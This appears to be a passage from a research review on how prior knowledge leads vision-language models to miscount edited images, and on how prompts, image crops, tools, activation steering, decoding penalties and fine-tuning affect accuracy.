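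Cropping the pictures reduced the share of "four" answers from 99 to 78 percent, but accuracy fell by almost 8 points, so the model must have given other wrong numbers instead. This also suggests that the prior was not the only obstacle, since weakening it should otherwise have made the model more accurate.

LLaVA-OneVision-S has a backbone of only half a billion parameters, and larger models may be better at using the information from their encoders. One could test more directly whether a model uses this information by altering its internal vectors so that the probe's answer changes from four to five, then checking whether the model's answer changes too. Vo and colleagues did not do this in their probe experiment.

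### Attention to the parts being counted

Researchers can also study how a model uses an image by measuring its *attention weights*, which determine how much each token draws on the other tokens available to it. Each layer of a backbone computes many sets of these weights in parallel, one per *attention head*. An instruction to look at the image might redirect a model that attends to the wrong part of the picture. If the model already attends to the right part and still answers wrongly, the error has some other cause.

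Alzahrani and colleagues found evidence that models pay too little attention to the relevant part of the picture when they answer wrongly. They marked the parts to be counted in every altered picture in CounterCount, then measured how much attention the last token before the answer gave to those parts. They averaged this over all heads and divided by the number of visual tokens covering the parts, so that large parts would not score higher because of their size. The parts received more attention when the answer was correct than when it was wrong, by 35.2 percent in Qwen3-VL-8B and 19.6 percent in Gemma-3-4B.

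Vo and colleagues mapped the attention of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that it could attend to the right part of an image and still answer incorrectly. When asked about an Audi logo with five rings, the model attended strongly to all five in the last layer but answered four. Maps from several layers show its attention shifting to the relevant parts in later layers. In another example, it attended to the right area but answered seven when the correct number was three. That answer looks like a miscount rather than a recalled number, since nearly all the edits in VLMBias change the usual number by one.

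These findings are compatible if attention to the right parts makes a correct answer more likely but does not guarantee it. The CounterCount figures compare averages, and the models still attended to the parts when they were wrong, though less. Vo and colleagues present individual maps without statistics. The maps show that a model can attend to every ring and still miscount, but not how often this happens.

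The CounterCount comparison does not establish that low attention causes errors, because the correct and incorrect answers came from different pictures. A clearly drawn part may both attract attention and be easy to count. Amplifying attention to the marked parts did make the models somewhat more accurate, so attention probably affects accuracy, but most of the errors remained.

Attention weights show where a token draws information from, but not what that information is. When a model attends to an Audi logo altered to have five rings, it might extract the number of rings, or only that the logo is Audi's. In the second case, closer attention could even strengthen the association with four rings. An instruction to look carefully could therefore direct a model to the right place without making it count the rings.

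### When the image overrides knowledge

Vision-language models sometimes follow the image even when it conflicts with prior knowledge. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied pictures of implausible scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun. GPT-4o wrote an unfinished sentence for each picture, in this case "The wolf is howling at the". The researchers tested whether a model would continue with "moon", which fits common knowledge, or "sun", which fits the picture.

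Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78 percent, and Gemma-3-12B gave it nearly 100 percent. With the picture, those probabilities fell to 17 and 0.02 percent, while "sun" rose to 26 and 44 percent. Across more than 430 such items per model, LLaVA-NeXT still favoured the knowledge-based word in 27 percent and Gemma in 24 percent.

This is nearly the reverse of VLMBias, where the canonical answer made up three quarters of all answers. But the two tests use very different items. A model can recognise the sun without counting anything, and Ortu and colleagues chose items in which the picture could change the answer. They removed items where a model already favoured the picture's word without seeing the picture. They also chose the picture's word from a list of words that fitted, using the one to which the model gave the highest probability after seeing the picture.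 Their percentages therefore do not estimate how often images override knowledge in general.

The study is more informative about where in the model the two answers compete. Each layer of a backbone contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a *feed-forward block*, which processes each token separately and is thought to supply much of a model's factual knowledge. Ortu and colleagues converted each block's output into word scores as if it were the model's final output. This is an approximation, because later layers normally process that output further. Attention blocks tended to favour the word that matched the picture, while feed-forward blocks tended to favour the word that matched prior knowledge, most strongly in the upper layers.

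In each model, the researchers then selected the 20 attention heads that most favoured the word matching the picture and the 20 that most favoured the word matching prior knowledge. In LLaVA-NeXT, the first group gave about 61 percent of its attention to the image and the second group about 29 percent.

Ortu and colleagues tested whether these heads influence the answer by changing their attention weights. They reduced the picture-favouring heads' attention to the image and increased the knowledge-favouring heads' attention to the text. LLaVA-NeXT then favoured the knowledge-based word for 74 percent of the items, and Gemma for up to 83 percent. The opposite change reduced LLaVA-NeXT's share to 16 percent. Changing the weights of 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect.

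The picture-favouring heads also seem to matter mainly when image and knowledge conflict. Suppressing their attention to the image did not change the models' accuracy on a standard test of whether objects appear in photographs, although removing the image reduced it to chance.

An instruction could in principle still change how these heads weigh image and text, because they affect the answer at the last position in the input, which comes after any instruction. Ortu and colleagues did not test this. Strengthening the picture-favouring heads would help only if the model had already extracted the right answer from the picture. The model can get the word "sun" directly from a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, but no single patch of the puma picture contains the number five.

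### When knowledge about a pictured subject resists the prompt

The way a prompt presents a subject can determine whether text overrides what a model remembers about it. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models a false statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked about the subject, using either its name or a photograph. They kept only cases in which the model could identify the subject and knew the true fact. The table shows how often some of the models answered from memory, in percent.

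| Model and question | Subject named | Subject pictured |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, country of a building | 2.2 | 83.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, birth year of a celebrity | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B, artist of a work | 13.1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, artist of a work | 4.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, artist of a work | 14.5 | 24.5 |
| Ministral-3-14B, country of a building | 91.1 | 98.3 |

Photographs often led to many more answers from memory, but not for every model or question. Of the seven models, only Gemma-3-27B showed a small difference for all types of question. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the larger Qwen and Ministral models still showed the difference.

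Paraselli and colleagues attribute the difference to how quickly a model recognises the subject. Normally, feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers add known facts to the vectors for the subject. When the prompt contains a name, the model can link it to the false statement early, and attention to the statement suppresses the addition of the old fact. The model needs more layers to recognise a subject in a photograph, and by the time it has linked the subject to the statement, it is too late to suppress the old fact.

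Three interventions on the smaller models support this explanation. Switching off the feed-forward blocks for the subject, five layers at a time, moved answers towards the false statement much more for photographs than for names. Stopping the subject's tokens from attending to the statement moved answers towards memory for names, but had little effect for photographs. Restoring the normal outputs of the feed-forward blocks largely cancelled the shift for names, which suggests that the statement had been influencing answers through those blocks.

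In the most direct test of the timing, the researchers inserted the photograph's vectors from a late layer into the first layer, so the model began with a picture it had already largely identified. The rate of answers from memory fell nearly to the rate for names.

The same delay could weaken a debiasing prompt. The instruction is text, while the puma appears only in the picture, so the model may recall the usual number of legs before the instruction can interfere. This is an inference, because a debiasing prompt, unlike a statement about Tokyo, doesn't supply a specific replacement for the recalled fact. Paraselli and colleagues also told the models to use "the context information and your knowledge", so their prompts allowed answers from memory.

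Researchers tested two changes to the prompt, neither of which told the models to ignore prior knowledge. One asked the models to reason step by step. For Ministral-3-8B, answers from memory about pictured subjects fell from 62 to 33 percent, but those about named subjects fell by about the same amount, so the gap between pictured and named subjects remained. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers from memory about pictured subjects rose from 36 to 43 percent. For Gemma-3-12B, they stayed at about 31 percent, and the gap narrowed only because the model answered from memory more often about named subjects.

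The other change replaced the name in the false statement with a photograph, so that the prompt showed the Eiffel Tower and said that the pictured subject was in Tokyo. When the question used the same photograph, all three models answered from memory less often, at close to the rate for names. A different photograph of the same subject had a weaker effect. A prompt can therefore influence what a model recalls about a pictured subject, at least when it contains something that closely matches the picture, which a general sentence about prior knowledge doesn't.

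### When a model answers the checks correctly but the question wrongly

If prior knowledge overrides evidence that a model has recognised, the model should be able to answer simple questions about that evidence and still get the main question wrong. *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with captions that had a missing word. One caption was about women playing something on a beach. The text alone suggested volleyball, but in the picture the women were playing soccer and the men were playing volleyball.

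The researchers asked each model whether the picture showed soccer, then whether the women were playing soccer and the men volleyball. They also asked about false combinations, such as whether the women were playing volleyball. They called a completion *biased* if the model gave a wrong word without the picture and kept it after seeing the picture. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly for biased completions and for corrected ones, as a range over four models.

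| Check | Biased completions | Corrected completions |
|---|---|---|
| The right object or activity is present | 64–93 | 78–99 |
| The right combinations are true | 74–89 | 89–98 |
| The false combinations are false | 16–30 | 53–61 |

The models that gave biased completions usually passed the first two checks but failed to reject the misleading alternative in the last. Their high scores on the first two are weak evidence that they recognised what was in the picture, because the correct answer was always yes for those checks and always no for the last. VLMs tend to answer yes, and a model that answered yes to everything would score 100 percent on the first two checks and zero on the last.

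Cases in which a model passed every check are more informative, because always answering yes would not be enough. Fang and colleagues divided these cases by how strongly the text favoured a wrong word over the right one:

prior strength = P(word favoured by the text) / [P(word favoured by the text) + P(right word)]

Both probabilities come from running the model without the picture. A strength of 0.99 means the model gave the favoured word 99 times the probability of the right one.

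The five models completed 93 to 98 percent of the captions correctly when the prior was below 0.99, and 90 to 96 percent when it was 0.99 or above. The stronger prior lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 7.8 points, depending on the model. Some groups contained only about 50 cases, so most of these differences could individually be due to chance, but all five were in the same direction.

Fang and colleagues also reworded captions to weaken the prior without changing what they described. In a caption about a mushroom that a woman is "holding up to" a girl, they changed the quoted phrase to "holding in front of". Such changes could alter the final word while the model still answered the checks correctly. The researchers selected these examples to show that the effect can occur, not to measure how common it is.

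In this test, the prior rarely determined the final answer of models that passed all the checks. Ding and colleagues similarly used their box test to attribute most wrong answers on VLMBias to failures to see. The comparison is indirect because the priors in Fang and colleagues' study came from a caption's wording, not from recognising a familiar subject. Fang and colleagues also suggest that larger models use the picture more reliably in simple conflicts like these.

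### What an instruction can do about each kind of failure

The probes and the behavioural tests use different standards for whether a model sees an edit, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. A probe tests whether a classifier trained for the purpose can extract the information, while a box or a check question tests whether the model itself can use it. A probe could detect an extra leg that the model fails to use in its answer, just as LLaVA-OneVision-S often miscounted rectangles that a probe could distinguish perfectly.

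If the encoder never captured the extra leg, no instruction can recover it. This may explain some of the low scores on VLMBias. The five models were correct on 17.57 percent of the altered shoe logos but only 0.44 percent of the altered car logos, which usually cover a much smaller part of the picture. When the encoder misses an edit, an instruction can only lead the model to a different guess, as in the heron example.

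If the visual tokens encode the extra leg but the backbone can't turn them into a count, an instruction may mostly replace the usual number with other wrong numbers, as the hint did for o4-mini. An instruction could still help if it triggers a counting skill the model already has, as the word "count" did for the Molmo models.

A debiasing prompt has the best chance of working when the backbone has worked out the right count but gives the usual one a higher probability. Even then, success depends on the size of the gap. For example, an instruction might double the odds of the correct answer, "five", relative to the usual answer, "four". If their probabilities were 40 and 60 percent, "five" rises to 57 percent and becomes the more likely answer. If they were 1 and 99 percent, "five" rises to about 2 percent, and even multiplying the odds by ten would raise it to only 9 percent.

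This could explain why debiasing prompts correct some answers and leave most unchanged. The prompts would mainly affect pictures for which the model already assigned similar probabilities to the correct answer and the usual one. Such pictures were probably uncommon on VLMBias, where models nearly always repeated their answers. Researchers could test this explanation in open models, whose output probabilities they can read directly, by selecting pictures for which a model correctly boxes every leg but still gives the usual number. They could then measure how much the instruction changes the odds between the two answers.

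## Changing the image or giving the model tools

Editing a picture before the model receives it changes the visual tokens, which an instruction can't do. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from the altered pictures in VLMBias, average accuracy rose by 21.09 points, compared with 1.87 points for the debiasing sentence.

### Removing the background

The researchers wanted to hide the surroundings that help a model recognise a familiar subject. They used a segmentation program to isolate the animals and logos, and also cropped the animal pictures, apparently to the lower half with the legs, as in their probe experiment. They had a language model write code to redraw the flags, and used scripts for the other domains. Some of these changes affected much more than the background. For example, the redrawn European Union flag looks substantially different from the original. The questions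 stayed the same. The table gives the results in percent, with other errors calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Correct, before | Correct, after | Canonical, before | Canonical, after | Other errors, before | Other errors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.59 | 42.54 | 76.63 | 39.74 | 6.78 | 17.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.02 | 40.73 | 76.79 | 39.99 | 7.19 | 19.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.88 | 39.65 | 76.62 | 32.74 | 9.50 | 27.61 |
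| o3 | 18.50 | 35.25 | 74.81 | 34.64 | 6.69 | 30.11 |
| o4-mini | 20.25 | 32.54 | 73.66 | 28.47 | 6.09 | 38.99 |
| Average | 17.05 | 38.14 | 75.70 | 35.12 | 7.25 | 26.74 |

The bias rate fell by 40.58 points, but other errors rose by 19.49 points, so accuracy rose by only about half as much as the bias rate fell. The ratio was 70 percent for Claude and 27 percent for o4-mini. Of the five models, o4-mini had the highest accuracy before the change and the lowest after it, even though its bias rate fell the most. It had responded similarly to the hint about unusual animals.

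In the two-route formula, the probability of recall *w* fell from 0.76 to 0.35, and the probability of a correct count *c* fell from 0.70 to 0.59. The models may have counted less accurately because they were now counting in pictures where they had previously relied on recall, and those pictures may be harder to count.

Reduced bias accounts for only part of the gain in accuracy from cropping. Cropping also makes the target fill more of the picture, so the encoder can devote more visual tokens to it, and removes other objects that a model might count by mistake. Both changes could help even a model with no prior. Size alone probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because tripling the width of the whole VLMBias pictures raised average accuracy by only 2.85 points. But enlarging the whole picture leaves a car's emblem as the same fraction of it, while a crop can make the emblem fill the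 frame. An experiment could separate these effects by testing a larger target with the subject still visible, and a hidden subject with the target at its original size.

For logos, the benchmark's design also contributed. In early trials, some models, including o4-mini, correctly counted four stripes on an altered Adidas logo against a white background, so Vo and colleagues put the logos on shoes and cars to make the task harder. These trials are good evidence that the setting matters, but removing the setting also removes a difficulty they added on purpose.

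Cropping an image to show only the legs does little for a model that can't count them, and it made the small LLaVA-OneVision-S less accurate.

Vo and colleagues did not test the unedited pictures without their backgrounds, where weaker recall should lower accuracy. The two-route formula estimates accuracy on unedited pictures by adding the correct and canonical rates on the matching counterfactual images. Removing the backgrounds lowered this estimate from 93 to 73 percent. The real loss might be smaller, since the formula also underestimates accuracy on the unedited pictures with their backgrounds, giving 93 percent when all five models scored 100 percent.

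### Blurring everything except the counted parts

Alzahrani and colleagues hid the subject without enlarging anything, by blurring everything in each CounterCount picture except the parts to be counted. The blur had a radius of 48 pixels, a tenth of the picture's width. With four answer options, accuracy on the altered pictures rose by an average of 4.3 points across sixteen models, and the bias rate fell by 4.8 points. Their written warning and instruction produced the same average changes.

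Blurring closed 8.5 percent of the gap to a perfect score on CounterCount, while removing the background closed 25 percent of the gap on VLMBias. Part of this difference could arise because the blurred images weren't enlarged, but the blur also hid the subject less thoroughly. Alzahrani and colleagues point out that the shape of a leg or a feather can reveal a bird. Their standard question also names the subject, so a model that can't recognise a blurred parrot is still told that it is a parrot. Blurring the image and using a general word such as "animal" in the question would better test how much recognition matters.

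The researchers tested several blur strengths on Qwen3-VL-8B and kept the most accurate one. A stronger blur slightly reduced that model's bias but did not improve its accuracy. Someone also had to draw a box around the parts in each picture beforehand, so the method shows the model where to look as well as hiding the surroundings. The written instruction needs no boxes and worked equally well on average on CounterCount. The two methods may have corrected different answers, in which case using them together might produce a larger gain, but Alzahrani and colleagues did not test the combination.

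### Boxes, crops and zoom panels

Sun and colleagues tested several such aids in PriVE-Tools, an extension of PriVE-Bench that changes the picture but keeps the question, accepted answers and scoring fixed. A *bounding box* marks the relevant region on the original image, and a *contour* traces its outline. A *crop* enlarges the region and removes much of the surroundings, while a *zoom panel* adds an enlarged view beside the full image. None contains labels or arrows that explain the edit. The researchers also left out filled-in regions and maps of the differences between the two pictures, which could have given the edit away or hidden it.

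Crops and zoom panels were available in all five domains. The table shows their average effect across the domains on results for counterfactual images, in percentage points.

| Model | Crop: accuracy | Crop: bias rate | Zoom panel: accuracy | Zoom panel: bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +4.5 | −4.3 | +4.2 | −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +10.1 | −9.5 | +11.8 | −10.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −2.5 | +3.4 | −1.4 | +1.2 |
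| Qwen3-VL-32B | −2.2 | +2.9 | −2.8 | +3.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | −2.4 | −0.8 | +0.5 | −5.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −5.7 | −2.8 | −8.3 | −1.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −7.2 | +9.2 | −5.2 | +6.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −1.6 | +3.6 | −0.7 | +2.8 |

Both commercial models improved with either view, and nearly all the canonical answers they stopped giving became correct ones. Of the six open models, only InternVL3.5-8B became more accurate with either view, by just half a point. Some of the smaller changes may be noise, but the losses of 5 to 8 points in Gemma-3-12B and InternVL3.5-38B are less likely to be.

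With the zoom panel, InternVL3.5-38B's bias rate fell by 1.8 points, but its other errors (answers that were neither correct nor canonical) rose by 10.1 points. The bias rate alone would therefore make the panel look mildly helpful. Gemma-3-12B's bias rate rose by 9.2 points with the crop, so the closer view made the model follow the prior more often.

The cause of the difference between the commercial and open models is unclear. The comparison includes only two commercial models, which may differ from the open ones in size, training and how they process several views at once. Sun and colleagues also used different judges for the two groups, but this is a less likely explanation because each model had the same judge with and without the view.

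Bounding boxes produced a similar split, raising accuracy by 5.5 points for the commercial models and lowering it by 6.1 for the open ones. These averages cover different domains because the researchers did not finish testing the open models with boxes on fashion items and common objects. Contours around tumours in the brain scans raised the commercial models' accuracy by 14.3 points, the largest average gain for either group, and lowered the open models' accuracy by 0.8.

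Outlining the objects to be counted raised the commercial models' accuracy on counting questions by only 0.7 points and lowered the open models' accuracy by 6.5 points. An outline shows a model where the wings of an altered bird are, but the model still has to keep track of how many it has counted.

Sun and colleagues built these views around the region they knew to be relevant, an advantage a model working alone would lack. A model that chose its own crop could miss the edit, but it could look at several regions in turn, while PriVE-Tools offers one fixed view. The tests also made the task harder than usual by stating the prior in the prompt and switching reasoning off, so the same views might help more with a neutral question or with reasoning on.

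### Showing the original picture too

Unlike a crop, a reference picture lets a model look for a difference instead of counting from scratch. In the paired mode of PriVE-Bench, Sun and colleagues showed the original and altered images together, with neutral labels, and asked the model to compare the relevant feature. Seven of the eight models became more accurate, and the average gain was about 5 percentage points. The table compares the paired mode with the most accurate single view in each domain, in percentage points averaged over all eight models.

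| Domain | Best view | Accuracy, best view | Bias rate, best view | Accuracy, both pictures | Bias rate, both pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of parts | Crop | −4.3 | +5.3 | −17.4 | +11.2 |
| Counting | Zoom panel | −3.1 | +1.0 | +12.1 | −20.3 |
| Fashion | Zoom panel | −2.5 | +3.0 | +9.9 | −7.9 |
| Common objects | Crop | +4.4 | −4.1 | +12.6 | −12.1 |
| Brain scans | Zoom panel | +5.3 | −10.5 | +7.8 | −4.2 |

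Showing both pictures helped most with common objects and counting. On counting questions, InternVL3.5-38B's accuracy rose from 4.0 to 32.6 percent, and GPT-5's rose from 15.1 to 26.7 percent. Even with the original for comparison, GPT-5 still gave the usual count 72.7 percent of the time.

When the edit had removed a part of the object, however, InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy fell from 31.0 to 1.2 percent. Sun and colleagues suggest that comparing two pictures may have made the task harder. A model could also have seen the part in the original and wrongly attributed it to the altered picture.

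The question changed as well, so the second picture alone doesn't explain the gains. Asking a model to compare two pictures hints that they might differ, and they always did. The model could therefore have gained accuracy just by becoming more willing to report a difference. Testing it on pairs of identical pictures would show whether this happened.

In Vo and colleagues' side-by-side test, the wording pushed the models in the opposite direction by asking whether the two animals had "the same number of legs". The models detected the difference in only 11.76 percent of pairs according to the published average, though the individual published scores average 11.43 percent. Scores ranged from 9 of the 91 pairs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14 for o4-mini.

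A random guess would have been right half the time, so the models strongly favoured yes. Asking whether the animals had *different* numbers of legs would have made yes the correct answer, and would have helped show how much of this preference came from VLMs' general tendency to say yes. The low scores still show that a reference picture is not enough for small edits like these, at least with this question. Most people who ask about a picture also don't have an unedited copy of it.

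### Letting the model crop and zoom for itself

Some models can run image tools while they reason. Vo and colleagues tested o4-mini in ChatGPT, where it could write Python code to crop or enlarge a picture, and compared it with the same model run without tools through OpenAI's API. Because ChatGPT limits the number of requests, they used only the largest version of each VLMBias picture.

o4-mini's accuracy on these pictures rose from 23.18 percent without tools to 25.08 percent with them, a gain of 1.9 points, and its bias rate fell by 2.11 points. Vo and colleagues also report a gain of 4.83 points, but that figure compares the 25.08 percent with o4-mini's average of 20.25 percent over all three picture sizes. Since o4-mini does better on large pictures, most of the 4.83 points come from picture size.

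Even the gain of 1.9 points could be chance. The test used a third as many answers as the full benchmark, so scores should vary more from run to run. If the variation grows as it would for independent answers, a difference below about 3.3 points is within two standard deviations. ChatGPT may also differ from the API in its settings and hidden instructions. The largest gain was on the rows and columns of game boards, where accuracy rose from 5.36 to 14.06 percent, but that is only about five more correct answers.

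The effect was small partly because o4-mini rarely used the tools. Averaged over the seven domains, it used them for 29.66 percent of the questions, ranging from 6.82 percent for illusions to 47.32 percent for patterned grids. It used them for only 10.87 percent of the logo questions, although a small emblem on a car is an obvious thing to zoom in on. Vo and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, which would give the model little reason to check, for example, whether an Audi in the image has four rings.

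When o4-mini used tools, its accuracy averaged 51.59 percent, 26.51 points above its overall accuracy with tools available. Vo and colleagues conclude that the tools are highly effective when used. But o4-mini selected which questions to use them on, and those questions may differ in difficulty from the rest. It may have used tools when it had already detected something odd, in which case it would have scored above average on those questions even without them.

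The chess results show that this comparison can be misleading. With tools available, o4-mini answered 51.04 percent of the questions about chess pieces correctly, and 75 percent of those where it used the tools. Without access to tools it scored 53.12 percent, so access did not raise its accuracy. The 75 percent probably reflects which boards it used the tools on.

A rough calculation for the whole benchmark gives a smaller effect. If having tools changed o4-mini's accuracy only on the 29.66 percent of questions where it used them, the overall gain of 1.9 points implies an average gain of about 6 points on those questions (1.9 / 0.2966), not 26.51. A direct test would make the model use tools on a random half of the questions and forbid them on the rest.

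Using tools more often would not necessarily solve the hardest cases. For animals, o4-mini used tools on 39.56 percent of the questions, more than in most domains. It was right on only 8.33 percent of those and gave the usual number of legs on 79.17 percent. Models trained to point at each leg are far more accurate. An instruction to crop before answering might increase tool use, but the model would still have to count the legs in the crop.

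When o4-mini had tools, its accuracy also rose with the time it spent on an answer. It did not show the decline that Vo and colleagues found for very long reasoning without tools. This comparison has the same weakness as the earlier one of reasoning lengths, because the model determined how long it worked. The group with the longest times also contains only nine answers.

Tests on other images also suggest that access to tools matters less than how a model uses them. VisualToolBench, a benchmark from the data and evaluation company Scale AI, tests models that call image tools themselves. o3 made 16,116 tool calls but did worse than GPT-5, which made 10,212. Gemini 2.5 Pro did 2.7 percent better without tools. Between 71 and 82 percent of mistakes were failures to perceive what was in the image, even though the models could crop and enlarge it. The images were not edited to contradict common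 knowledge, so prior knowledge probably explains few of these failures.

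## Changing the model instead of the prompt

Developers and researchers who have a model's weights can train it further or adjust its internal values while it runs. Where researchers compared these methods with a prompt instruction on the same questions, training usually corrected many more errors than the instruction, while adjusting internal values did about as well or slightly better.

### Adding a direction to the activations

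A model's *activations* are the vectors it computes while processing an input. *Activation steering* adds a fixed vector to them to push the model's answers in a chosen direction. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) used it to push three models towards relying on the picture or on prior knowledge. Their pictures come from Visual CounterFact, the collection with the blue strawberry. It has 575 recoloured objects and 877 pictures that reverse the usual sizes of two objects, such as a fly larger than a strawberry.

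To find the vector, they showed a model each altered picture with two questions, such as "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" At each layer *l*, they recorded the activation *h* at the last token of the prompt. They then subtracted the "most" activation from the "this" activation and averaged the difference over the collection:

*S*ₗ = average of [*h*ₗ(this) − *h*ₗ(most)]

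The picture is the same for both questions, so the average should mostly contain the difference between reading an attribute from the picture and recalling it. While the model answers a question, the researchers add *S*ₗ to the activation at the last token in several consecutive layers, usually from the middle of the backbone onwards. They add the opposite vector to push the model towards the usual answer.

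The table shows how often steering changed an answer from the usual attribute to the one in the picture. It also shows the largest rise in attention to the image from steering, and the largest rise from only changing "most" to "this" in the question. All figures are percentages.

| Model and question | Answers changed | Attention, steering | Attention, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, colour | 89.9 | +40.0 | +13.1 |
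| Qwen2-VL-7B, colour | 93.6 | +21.8 | +12.8 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, colour | 94.0 | +19.5 | +11.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, size | 66.9 | +10.9 | +3.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, size | 85.5 | +14.1 | +4.7 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, size | 71.4 | +2.4 | +1.1 |

Steering towards the picture worked for 92.5 percent of the colour answers and 74.6 percent of the size answers on average. Steering in the opposite direction worked for only 53 and 42 percent.

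These rates probably overstate how well steering would work in practice. Golovanevsky and colleagues applied it only to inputs that a model had first answered wrongly, so the rates don't measure how many correct answers it would spoil. They also report the layers where steering worked best. They describe no separate set of test pictures, so they may have tested the vectors on the pictures used to create them.

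Steering raised attention to the image more than the new wording did, but this does not show that it improves accuracy more. On the size questions, Janus-Pro's attention to the image hardly changed, yet steering reversed 71.4 percent of its answers. The wording alone was also very effective. When the question asked about "this" object, the models were right for 82 to 94 percent of the altered pictures, and their colour errors were typically close to the right colour, such as gold for orange. They struggled mainly with questions about "most" objects, often giving the colour in the picture instead of the usual one. A method that pushes models towards the picture therefore had little to correct in this collection.

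The experiment didn't test counting. Steering worked less well for size, which requires comparing two objects, than for colour, and it may work even less well for leg counts. Steering can make a model prefer "five" to "four" if both answers are available, but a fixed vector can't contain the number of legs in a new picture. The method requires no training, but someone has to find suitable layers for each model and type of question. For LLaVA-NeXT, the best layers were 16 to 19 for colour and 10 to 18 for size.

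### Amplifying attention to the counted parts

Because models attended less to the counted parts when they answered wrongly, Alzahrani and colleagues tried raising that attention directly in fourteen open models. An attention head gives each token a score *z*, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The researchers changed the scores of the visual tokens:

*z* + log *α* for tokens covering the counted parts

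*z* + log *β* for all other visual tokens

The head exponentiates the scores before it normalises them, so adding log *α* to a token's score multiplies its weight by *α* relative to unchanged tokens. For example, if the counted parts receive 10 percent of a head's attention and nothing else changes, setting *α* to 3 raises their share to 25 percent (0.3 / 1.2). Setting *β* to 1 leaves the weights for the rest of the image unchanged before normalisation, and setting it to 0 stops that head from attending to the rest of the image.

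They tried *α* = 2 and *α* = 3, each with and without hiding the rest of the image, on the 5, 7 or 10 percent of heads that best distinguished the marked parts from their surroundings. They kept the best of these 12 settings for each model. Accuracy on the altered pictures in CounterCount rose by an average of 3.3 points with four answer options and 2.7 points on open questions. With four options, the bias rate fell by 4.0 points. The gains ranged from 0.9 points for Gemma-4-31B, one of the most accurate models, to 5.8 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

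Alzahrani and colleagues treat these gains as an upper bound, partly because choosing the best of 12 settings after seeing the results also favors settings that did well by luck. If each setting changed 40 of a model's 554 answers, with gains and losses equally likely, a single setting's effect would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, and the best of 12 independent settings would gain nearly 2 points by chance alone. The real settings overlap, so the effect of luck is probably smaller. Luck may still help explain why only two of the fourteen models had the same best setting for both question formats.

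The other advantage was that people had marked the parts by hand. Someone who can outline the legs in a picture can usually count them too, so the method is more useful for studying errors than for correcting them. Even with both advantages, its average gain was slightly smaller than the 4.3 points from the written warning and instruction, which require neither marked pictures nor access to the weights. The comparison is approximate because the 4.3-point figure includes two commercial models on which the attention experiment could not be run.

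### Penalising answers that don't depend on the image

Another approach compares a model's scores for each answer with and without the picture. If "four" scores just as highly when the picture is missing, the score probably reflects prior knowledge. A *decoding penalty* lowers such scores before the model chooses its next token. A common form is

*s*′(*a*) = (1 + *λ*) *s*(*a* | *I*, *q*) − *λ* *s*(*a* | *I*₀, *q*)

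Here *s* is the model's score for answer *a* before conversion to a probability, *I* is the picture, *q* is the question and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. *I*₀ is a blank or distorted picture, or no picture.

To see what this does, let *L* be the logarithm of the odds of "five" against "four". It equals the difference between their scores, so

*L*′ = *L*(*I*) + *λ* [*L*(*I*) − *L*(*I*₀)]

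The penalty amplifies any change the picture makes to an answer's probability. Suppose "five" has a probability of 1 percent without the picture and 40 percent with it, and "four" is the only other answer. With *λ* = 0.5, the penalty raises "five" to 84 percent. If the picture left "five" at 1 percent, the penalty would not change it.

This could backfire on questions like the puma one, since models seem to recall the usual number mainly after recognising the subject in the picture. If including the picture makes "four" more likely, a penalty based on the model's output without the picture would push it further towards "four". A distorted copy might work better if it obscured the legs but left the puma recognisable.

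*Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared penalties with other methods on ViSiP-Bench, a collection of 4,500 pictures of rare but possible scenes. In one example, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. When asked what he wrote, most of the leading models answered 114.

The researchers first asked a model each four-option question without the picture and treated its answer as that model's prior. They then left out the questions it had answered correctly. This avoids assuming that all models have the same prior knowledge. Ma and colleagues found that assumption unreliable, since models agreed on fewer than 80 percent of priors.

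Without any intervention, Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 51.3 percent of the remaining questions and kept its prior answer on 42.7 percent. An instruction to focus on the image raised accuracy to 53.0 percent, closing 3.5 percent of the gap to a perfect score. Amplifying attention uniformly across the image, with no marked regions, instead raised it to 52.1 percent. A decoding penalty that compares the image with a distorted copy raised accuracy to 55.5 percent. Another, which compares the image with text alone and also amplifies attention to the image, raised it to 55.2 percent.

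The penalties gained about 4 points, more than twice as much as the instruction. Their main drawback is the extra computation, since the model has to process two versions of the input. They also require the scores for possible next tokens, which users of commercial models often can't obtain in full.

### Prompting and training compared

*Supervised fine-tuning* continues a model's training on examples with correct answers. *Reinforcement learning* scores the model's own answers and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, compared both methods with a prompt on the same test.

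The conflict in their test comes from a false assumption in the question, not from prior knowledge. For example, a question about a photograph of a dog surfing asks for the colour of a ball that isn't there. GPT-4o-mini wrote such questions by replacing an object, an attribute or a relationship in ordinary questions about photographs, and people checked the results. The collection has 20,000 questions, 2,000 of them for testing. The correct reply points out the false assumption, and a reply that accepts it counts as a hallucination.

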